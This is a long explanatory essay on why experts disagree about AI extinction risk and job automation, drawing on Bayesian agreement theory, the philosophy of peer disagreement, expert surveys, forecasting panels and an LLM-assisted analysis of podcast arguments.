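In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who meet certain conditions can't knowingly give different probabilities to the same event. They must revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and they must share a prior, meaning they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their current probabilities must also be common knowledge, so that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the two people's rationality must be common knowledge too.

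Rational people don't have to show each other their evidence to agree, because their probabilities already reveal a lot about it. Suppose Ana and Ben both gave an AI-caused catastrophe a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then read a different confidential report. Ana's report doubled her odds to 2 to 9 (about 18%), and Ben's halved his to 1 to 18 (about 5%). When Ana announces her 18%, Ben can work out that her evidence doubled her odds, even if she can't tell him what it was. If the reports are independent, he should double his own odds. Ana should halve hers for the same reason, and both return to 10%.

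In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson wrote that honest disagreement of this kind is impossible in theory. They also noted that Aumann needed many strong assumptions. The AI dispute meets hardly any of those assumptions.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the assumption of identical priors especially doubtful in practice. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 adversarial collaboration that traced much of the disagreement about AI risk to differences in worldview.

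The two camps' probabilities aren't common knowledge either. Hubinger's 10% and MIRI's 90% are estimates of different things. Carlsmith's figure varied with his mood, and a figure like that is a poor guide to the evidence behind it. People may also adjust the number they give in public to sound sensible or to raise the alarm.

The two camps also don't take each other's rationality for granted. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers reason about AI risk, records six who argued that people play down or deny the danger, for instance because it unsettles them. Another speaker attributed talk of extinction to the status anxiety of men who fear smarter machines. Ana and Ben might both be perfectly rational, but if each suspects the other of denial or status anxiety, neither will treat the other's figure as a summary of evidence.

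### How the same event can drive people apart

Suppose again that Ana and Ben both start at 10%. This time they see the same evidence, an AI running a company for a year without incident. To update by Bayes' rule, each multiplies the old odds of catastrophe by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of such a year if catastrophe is coming divided by the chance of such a year if it isn't.

| | Ana | Ben |
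|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe before the event | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a quiet year if catastrophe is coming | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a quiet year otherwise | 40% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | ½ |
| Chance of catastrophe after the event | about 18% | about 5% |

Ana and Ben reach the same two probabilities as they did after the confidential reports, but this time sharing them won't restore agreement, because both already have the same information about the company. They initially gave catastrophe the same probability, but they never shared a prior in Aumann's sense, which also includes how likely a quiet year would be if catastrophe were coming. They disagreed about that from the start. If each kept interpreting quiet years the same way and treated every year as independent evidence, Ana would reach 78% and Ben 0.3% after five such years.

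The event divides them on extinction, but their forecasts about work would probably move in the same direction. An AI that can run a company can do a great deal of paid work, whether or not it is dangerous, so both should now expect more economic substitution.

Ana's reading can follow from a single further belief. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people can agree about how evidence arises and still change their beliefs in opposite directions, if they disagree about some other factor that affects the evidence. Here that factor could be whether dangerous AI would be patient, meaning that it would wait before causing harm. Suppose both think that patient dangerous AI would get through the year without incident 90% of the time, and careless dangerous AI only 10% of the time. Ana gives an 87.5% chance that dangerous AI would be patient,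 and Ben gives 12.5%. Ana therefore puts the chance of a quiet year before a catastrophe at 87.5% × 90% + 12.5% × 10% = 80%, while Ben puts it at 20%. They would do better to discuss whether dangerous AI would be patient than to argue about the company.

Psychologists have seen similar splits in experiments. In 1991 Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that ended safely. Both groups became more certain of their original views about its safety. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the safe ending as a sign that the safeguards worked, while opponents took any breakdown as a sign of danger. A contained AI failure could divide Ana and Ben in the same way.

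In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became surer of what they already thought. Jern and colleagues describe an unbiased reader who would do the same, though many psychologists have called this response plainly irrational. This reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks that most experts probably believe otherwise and that researchers tend to find what they expect. In the paper's example, this reader should discount the unfavourable study and end up about 88% sure. A reader with the opposite beliefs should go from 20% to 12%.

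Jern and colleagues say only that the experiment can't rule out that participants reasoned like this, not that they did. They also generated random problems with the kinds of structure that allow rational divergence, and it occurred in about 5% to 12% of them. Rational divergence is therefore possible but not the normal result, and anyone who uses it to explain a disagreement should be able to name the belief that causes it.

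In the usual models of learning, two people who know how to read the evidence, and who don't rule out the truth at the start, end up agreeing given enough evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that a very small doubt about how to read the evidence can be enough to prevent this. In their model, two people watch the same endless series of signals and learn exactly how often each signal occurs. They can still disagree about which state of the world would produce those frequencies, and each may be almost certain that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

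Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with three papers in it would impress her, but one with 2,000 would make her start to doubt the journal. Ana might likewise find ten passed safety tests reassuring but grow suspicious of ten thousand without a single failure. The result holds when people's doubts leave a fair amount of room for very surprising frequencies, but fails when they leave almost none. Even when it holds, two people's views can grow closer for a long time before they diverge.

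### Whether to move towards an opponent

Philosophers ask how far people should change their minds when they learn that an "epistemic peer", someone equally well placed to judge, disagrees with them. On the equal weight view, a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from David Christensen in which two friends calculate each diner's share of a meal in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been equally accurate in the past, each should now think the two answers about equally likely. Either friend may discount the other's answer for an independent reason, such as the other having drunk too much wine, but not merely because the answers differ.

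Adam Elga defends this view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He imagines two friends who judge the same long series of races. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, that friend could eventually conclude, after enough disagreements, that the other was the worse judge without checking any results. Elga thinks this is absurd.

Defenders of steadfast views think people can reasonably stand firm when a peer disagrees. Peter van Inwagen argues that someone may have an insight that the peer lacks and that can't be put into words. Critics usually reply that the peer may have private insights too. Other defenders hold that the same evidence can justify more than one opinion, or that people have to trust their own judgement in the end.

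Jennifer Lackey and Thomas Kelly take positions in between. Lackey thinks that people may stand firm when they had very strong justification beforehand, as with 2 + 2 = 4. Kelly thinks that people should weigh the original evidence as well as the two opinions. In one of his examples, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They average their estimates to 80%, so they now agree but are still badly wrong. If a dialogue led Ana and Ben to agree, that alone wouldn't show that their new estimate was more accurate.

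Neither camp has a record of forecasting extinction, so nobody can show that the two are peers or that one is better placed to judge. The Encyclopedia entry suggests treating such cases like disagreements between peers, just as we might treat two people as equally heavy when nobody can tell who is heavier, even though their weights almost certainly differ. On the equal weight view, then, Ana and Ben should both move to a middle estimate despite the lack of a record. That estimate depends on how they average their views. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.5% is about 10%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.4%.

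On the steadfast view, both may keep their figures if each weighed the evidence well, but each already believes they did. Lackey's exception helps little, since neither 20% nor 0.5% is nearly as secure as simple arithmetic. On Kelly's view, how far they should move depends on what the evidence supports, which is what they were already arguing about.

In practice, opponents often don't regard each other as peers, and Elga thinks the equal weight view allows for this. He describes two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls and how much rights matter in ethics, so each has grounds to expect the other to be wrong about abortion too. Ana could reason this way about Ben if he rejected instrumental convergence and trusted the market to make AI safe, and Ben could reason the same way about Ana. This explains why neither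 changes their mind, but it doesn't show which of them is right. They agree about the future of work, however, which gives each some reason to respect the other's judgement.

Sometimes people also disagree about what counts as evidence. One person may think the history of earlier technologies is the best guide to AI, while another may think AI is too different for that history to be much use. Philosophers call this a deep disagreement, and they are divided about whether argument can resolve it.

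### Motives, groups and careers

People also hold on to opinions for reasons that have little to do with whether those opinions are true. In motivated reasoning, they judge evidence partly by whether they like the conclusion it supports. People in either camp can have such motives. Someone who dreads extinction has a reason to deny the danger, and someone who has spent years trying to prevent it has a reason to think the work was necessary. An economist may prefer a future in which the main problems are economic.

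Rational people can also diverge, so experiments like the one on the death penalty are weak evidence of motivated reasoning. More recently, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how far people revise their beliefs. The collaborators had published rival theories about which political groups are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, but the only one they could all accept was how much people update when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 Americans in total, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People with extreme politics were often more rigid than moderates, but this effect was also very small. The participants were members of the public judging political claims, so the results provide little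 direct evidence about AI experts. They are still a reason to be wary of dismissing people as closed-minded because their views are extreme.

Claims that AI experts are biased are more common than measurements of that bias. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that vested interests, mostly financial, distort the debate through motivated reasoning and groupthink. These mechanisms are well established in other settings, but that evidence doesn't show how far they have shifted anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

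When like-minded people discuss a subject, they also tend to finish with more extreme views than they began with, an effect known as group polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated it in Colorado in 2005 by asking small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and people within each group differed less.

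Both AI camps offer good conditions for polarization. Many people who worry about extinction share employers, friends and online forums, and economists and the founders of automation start-ups have circles of their own. Field writes that online debate about extinction has begun to turn "tribal", but showing polarization would require measuring experts' views before and after they talk among themselves. Shared surroundings also make agreement less informative, because colleagues who read the same things are less likely to have reached their conclusions independently.

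Both camps have careers and funding at stake. MIRI would lose its purpose if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and Mechanize would lose much of its appeal to investors if full automation were a century away. Superforecasters may want to protect a reputation for resisting dramatic predictions, although they may seem more neutral because few of them have built a career on AI.

Reviews have found that drug trials favour the product more often when its manufacturer pays for them. A similar comparison of AI experts would be hard to interpret, because people choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Few people would apply to MIRI if they thought extinction impossible, or to Mechanize if they thought automation a disaster. Following the same experts as they changed employers would be more informative. Until someone does that, an expert's financial interest is a good reason to check their argument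 carefully, but not a good reason to reject it.

Public commitment can also make people harder to move. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked people to judge the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers. Those who had already written down their own judgement gave in less often. In that experiment commitment helped people stick to the truth, so stubbornness alone doesn't show that someone is wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be an awkward title to disown after concluding that the risk was small, and *The future of AI is already written* would be awkward to disown if automation stalled. A numerical estimate is easier to revise than titles like these. Carlsmith publicly raised his, although one case is only an anecdote.

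### Choosing whom to trust

Nobody can check every step of these arguments alone, so people rely partly on experts, and each camp tends to trust its own authorities. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that a newcomer trying to identify the real experts could look at their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record. In this dispute, most of these are inconclusive. Both camps have distinguished members and interests at stake. A newcomer may not be able to follow the arguments, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

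Two people can also come to trust the same source differently without either being biased. Suppose a believer is 80% sure that dangerous AI would hide its intentions, and a doubter is only 20% sure. Both hear an unfamiliar professor say that it wouldn't. Each had thought the professor equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the believer's confidence that the professor is a good judge should fall from 50% to 34%, while the doubter's should rise to 60%. Both should also move towards the professor's opinion, with their belief that AI would hide its intentions falling to 63% for the believer and 10% for the doubter. But the believer now has reason to give less weight to the professor's next claim. If the professor had taken the opposite view, the doubter would have lost trust instead.

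Forecasts about work can correct this kind of drift, because the believer and the doubter can both check within a few years whether the professor correctly predicted which jobs AI would take over. That record would be weaker evidence about the professor's judgement on extinction, since someone can understand how firms adopt technology without knowing whether a powerful AI would hide its intentions.

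## What surveys and recorded interviews show about the disagreement

Ana and Ben are fictional, and real experts may differ in other ways. To find out how, some researchers have sent experts questionnaires, and others have analyzed the arguments experts make in long interviews.

### Tools and agents

In a survey published in February 2025, Field asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs to find out which ones go together with worry about catastrophe. Most of the 1,090 people who received the questionnaire had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others were mainly PhD students, plus some LinkedIn contacts and researchers on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. About one in ten replied, and two-thirds of those were academics. The average scores for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

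Respondents rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with nine statements based on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

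The experts divide less neatly than the labels suggest. Their average response to the statement about tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, and responses were typically about one point from that average. If half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the typical distance would have been two points. Many respondents evidently gave answers nearer the middle.

Agreement on one statement can also hide disagreement on another. About 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the paper's abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think the public is too frightened of dam failures and still want dam engineers to worry about them.

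The two outlooks resemble the normal-technology and extinction-risk positions. Field didn't ask whether AI would take over human work, so the results can't show how either outlook relates to the economic-substitution position.

### Would teaching change minds?

Respondents who knew less about AI safety theory also tended to worry less. In the survey, 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little about it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, and recommends that communication about AI safety start with the basic concepts.

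The link is weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The gap was larger on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we can, compared with 41% of the others.

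Even a strong link wouldn't show that learning the concepts causes worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers are likely to know the vocabulary and to be worried, whichever came first, and most of those in the sample came from a fellowship for people interested in AI safety. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so inferring cause from correlation would also suggest that teaching them more of it would reduce their worry.

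People can also believe something without knowing the technical term for it. Few respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

The survey also tested persuasion directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three warned about technology: one by Stuart Russell about AI, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies, and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner about rapid AI progress. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

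This test is also inconclusive. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. Groups that small could reveal only a large effect. A good course might still change experts' minds, but the correlation doesn't show that it would.

### How the question shapes the answer

The best-known figure for experts' views on extinction comes from a much larger survey. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of the researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this question and reports that 1,321 people answered it. The median was 5%, but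 the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

The question has no deadline, and it covers more than extinction. Someone who expected people to lose influence gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, while everyone stayed alive and comfortable, could reasonably have answered 50%. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity were therefore reporting the answer to a broader question.

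Grace and colleagues gave another group a version of the question that counted only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. A narrower event can't be more likely, yet the median was higher, at 10%. Mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The two groups were different people, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many of them had no settled estimate before they were asked.

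Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

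This objection applies to the questions that contain the assumption, but the main extinction question doesn't, so a researcher who thought such machines impossible could have answered zero. Dietterich also complained that most respondents don't analyse the risk carefully and don't have to justify their figures. That complaint is harder to answer, and the jump from 5% to 10% supports it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Judging by that jump, specifying one might have raised the estimates.

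Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a fair reason to ask, but only roughly 14% of the 20,000 or so researchers invited took part, which makes the answer harder to interpret. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, pointed out to Scientific American that the organisers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might rank the dangers differently.

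Forecasts about work depend on wording too. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether firms would adopt it.

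The date for occupations had been 2164 in the previous survey, a year earlier, a difference of 48 years. Within one of the surveys, asking about "occupations" rather than "tasks" changed the date by 69 years. A writer could cite the same survey as evidence that AI researchers expect machines to take over human work within a generation or that they don't expect it this century.

### Panels that ask about both dangers

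*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a panel that follows how the same people's views develop, which a one-off survey can't do. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry answer new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If dialogue brought all their best guesses into agreement, the half that came from uncertainty would remain.

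*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that runs the panel, uses an unusually precise definition of AGI. The AI must outperform a very good human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they will, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

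This definition is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, but the answers aren't a forecast of economic substitution. The definition leaves out physical work, and few employers would replace a worker with a machine that cost five times as much.

In the next survey, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

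| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the panel's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2% to 10%. Its estimates for extinction alone would have to be lower, because the question also covers less severe outcomes. The catastrophe could also result from misuse of an obedient AI.

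The experts considered smaller disasters much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In their written reasons, they disagreed about whether such events would lead governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. The near-miss scenario of Cappelen and colleagues depends on the same question.

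Because the panel answers questions about both AGI and catastrophe, its data could show whether the people who expect AGI soonest also worry most. The medians can't show this because each one summarizes a single question. If the median answers rate AGI likely and catastrophe unlikely, most panelists might hold both views, or few might.

The panel also gives some idea of how quickly experts' views change without organised dialogue. In summer 2025 and again the following spring, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their original forecast. But the scale measures overall importance, so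 someone who expects AI to enrich everyone and someone who expects it to kill everyone could both give it the top score.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including extinction-related dangers and job losses, on a single scale. The experts gave their ratings over three rounds in late 2025 and could read each other's reasons before revising them. They gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would have catastrophic results within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. Even with practical countermeasures, they put the chance of catastrophic results above 10% both for dangerous capabilities and for inequality and unemployment.

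Similar ratings for the two dangers can reflect different kinds of harm, so they don't show that both are equally serious. Saeri and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina meets the financial threshold. An expert could rate unemployment highly because of lost income and dangerous capabilities just as highly because of potential deaths. The category of dangerous capabilities also combines misuse, accidents and AI that pursues goals of its own, so its 21.5% isn't an estimate for uncontrollable AI alone.

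### Economists expect powerful AI but modest change

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists who study AI and found that most don't hold the economic-substitution position, although they might seem the group most likely to hold it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026) lists 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public in the sample. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

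The researchers described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human's. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that this scenario would be the closest of the three to reality. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI could do almost any freelance software job that would take a person five days.

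Respondents then forecast the American economy under each scenario. With rapid progress, the median economist expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year and 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% in 2025. Respondents attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The typical economist therefore still expected more than half of adults to be in the labour force twenty years after machines could do most human tasks as cheaply as people.

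The economists gave reasons similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They said that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that some sectors will still depend on human labour, and that power stations and data centres take years to build. They also expected an ageing population to slow growth. Some said existential risk from AI could invalidate their forecasts, but the median forecast barely reflects that risk.

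Their forecasts for the rapid scenario were far from certain, with 80% ranges of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050 and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation. The policies they preferred mostly suited the milder outcomes. About 72% supported retraining, and only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. If that is right, an impressive new AI system is unlikely to bring economists into agreement, because they could all agree about what the system can do and still disagree about whether it will put anyone out of work.

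People who build AI seem more open to sudden change. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

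The company researchers may have known about progress that the academics hadn't seen, but their choice of job or their financial interests could also explain the difference. Field and colleagues spoke to too few people to separate these explanations. Their question still matters to both positions, because AI that improved itself quickly could leave less time to correct its goals and also remove the bottlenecks that economists' arguments rely on.

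### Testing the distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues had to judge the distraction argument mainly from examples. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about various dangers.

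Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes the public care less about everything else. Random assignment rules out the explanation that different kinds of people read different news.

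The experiments are weaker evidence about politics. People can add one worry to another, but ministers have limited time, so working on superintelligence leaves them less time to help redundant workers. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas Mollick complains about years of coverage.

### Taking interviews apart

Questionnaires are better at recording what people believe than why they believe it. In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for those reasons in the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host typically interviews scientists and business leaders for two or three hours. The September 2026 version of the paper covers nearly 500 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

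The three researchers sort the premises of an argument into five types. Factual premises concern the present or the past. Forecasts concern the future, as in "AI will make many jobs go away." Causal premises link a cause to an effect, as in "automation produces wealth gaps." Evaluative premises state that something is good or bad, and definitional premises fix the meaning of a term.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, and extracted the conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and produced a final version, yielding 1,943 conclusions. The models also added premises that speakers seemed to rely on but hadn't stated, and 76% of the conclusions needed at least one such premise.

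Two doctoral students checked how well the models extracted arguments. They extracted the arguments from 30 of the models' summaries themselves and then judged the models' attempts. In November 2025, one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. When they repeated the exercise with output from June 2026, they accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. This is reassuring, although they worked from the summaries instead of the recordings and used the same 30 both times. They did not check the next stage, which produced the main results.

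In that stage, the models paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and checked whether one person could hold both. On extinction, 82% of the 9,182 pairs were incompatible. On jobs, only 37% of the 2,358 pairs were incompatible, so an optimist and a pessimist about employment often don't contradict each other. For each incompatible pair, the models then searched for the premises that clashed. They marked a clash as a root disagreement if it didn't depend on any other clash.

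Raw counts of root disagreements could mislead, because people who state many facts have more opportunities to disagree about facts. The researchers therefore compared each count with a baseline, the share expected if every premise were equally likely to cause a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Extinction: root disagreements | Extinction: baseline | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
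| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder. On both topics, speakers disagreed about facts and values less often than the baseline would predict, and about forecasts much more often. They also disagreed about causes more often than the baseline would predict, though for jobs the difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

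New evidence may do more to resolve disagreements about jobs than disagreements about extinction. Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs concern what will happen, and time will settle many of those. The largest group of root disagreements about extinction concerns how things work. Disagreement of that kind led Ana and Ben to draw opposite conclusions from the same quiet year, so new events may not bring people like them closer to agreement until they have discussed what those events would mean.

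The models also grouped arguments that rely on the same mechanism. Twelve pessimists about extinction argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, the most common argument in that group. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, and others that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it. On jobs, 17 optimists argued that automating routine tasks moves people into better work, as it has before. Some pessimists thought this pattern would break once machines could also do the thinking.

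### LeCun against Yampolskiy, Altman against Dalio

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, hold nearly opposite views of AI risk. Field cites LeCun as putting the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at under 1% and Yampolskiy as putting it at 99%.

In the interviews, LeCun argues that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add safeguards as they go, as engineers did when they refined the turbojet over decades. If some AI systems turn bad, he says, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, even while modifying itself, and that a fatal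 mistake would leave no second chance.

The models found seven clashes between these arguments, of which three were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace (a forecast)
- whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable (causal)
- whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance (factual)

The other four sources of disagreement, including whether developers can reliably build obedience into AI, depend on the first. The list doesn't include values, because both men regard extinction as unacceptable.

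LeCun and Yampolskiy use 23 premises between them, of which 12 are factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definitional. If their root disagreements were spread in proportion to these premises, 52% would be factual and 13% would be about forecasts. Each of those two types makes up a third of the root disagreements, so fewer are factual than expected and more are about forecasts.

Two of the three roots, though, depend on Yampolskiy's claim that there would be no second chance, so they may be one disagreement. The two men's conclusions may also be compatible. LeCun thinks the danger is manageable, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee safety permanently. Airlines manage the danger of crashes well, even though nobody can guarantee that planes will never crash. The two men may actually differ on how long control has to last and whether people could survive a failure.

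Sam Altman and Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, agree that automation will eliminate jobs. Altman expects AI to improve other jobs and create new ones, and expects society to become much richer. Dalio thinks automation is beneficial on average but widens gaps in wealth and opportunity. He thinks governments should treat the widening gaps as an emergency.

The models identified four root disagreements. Two are causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether the job losses will correct themselves without government action. The other two are evaluative: whether the transition is desirable on balance, and whether harm to some people calls for urgent action even if most people benefit. Evidence about wages and wealth could help resolve the causal disagreements, but Altman and Dalio might have to negotiate over the other two.

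This example isn't typical, since values account for only 6.7% of root disagreements about jobs overall. It also shows that the labels involve judgement. In both disagreements labelled causal, the models contrasted a forecast by Altman, such as that AI will create new jobs, with a causal claim by Dalio, so they could have labelled both as disagreements about forecasts. The split between forecasts and causes is therefore less reliable than their combined share, which is about 66% for extinction and 86% for jobs.

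Two other pairs have disagreements closer to those already discussed. The economist Paul Krugman and the investor Kai-Fu Lee disagree about whether machines can already replace many workers and whether they will soon do so on a large scale. People will eventually be able to check the answers to both questions. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether the case for extinction risk is testable and coherent. Barnett and colleagues make a complaint similar to Andreessen's. More evidence is unlikely to help when one side doesn't accept that the other has made a testable claim.

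### What the interviews leave out

All this evidence comes from one podcast. Fridman chose the guests, and they agreed to a long public conversation, so they aren't a random sample of experts. The evidence also combines interviews from 2018 with interviews from 2026, and guests may have changed their minds since they spoke. Dalio spoke in 2019 and Altman in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

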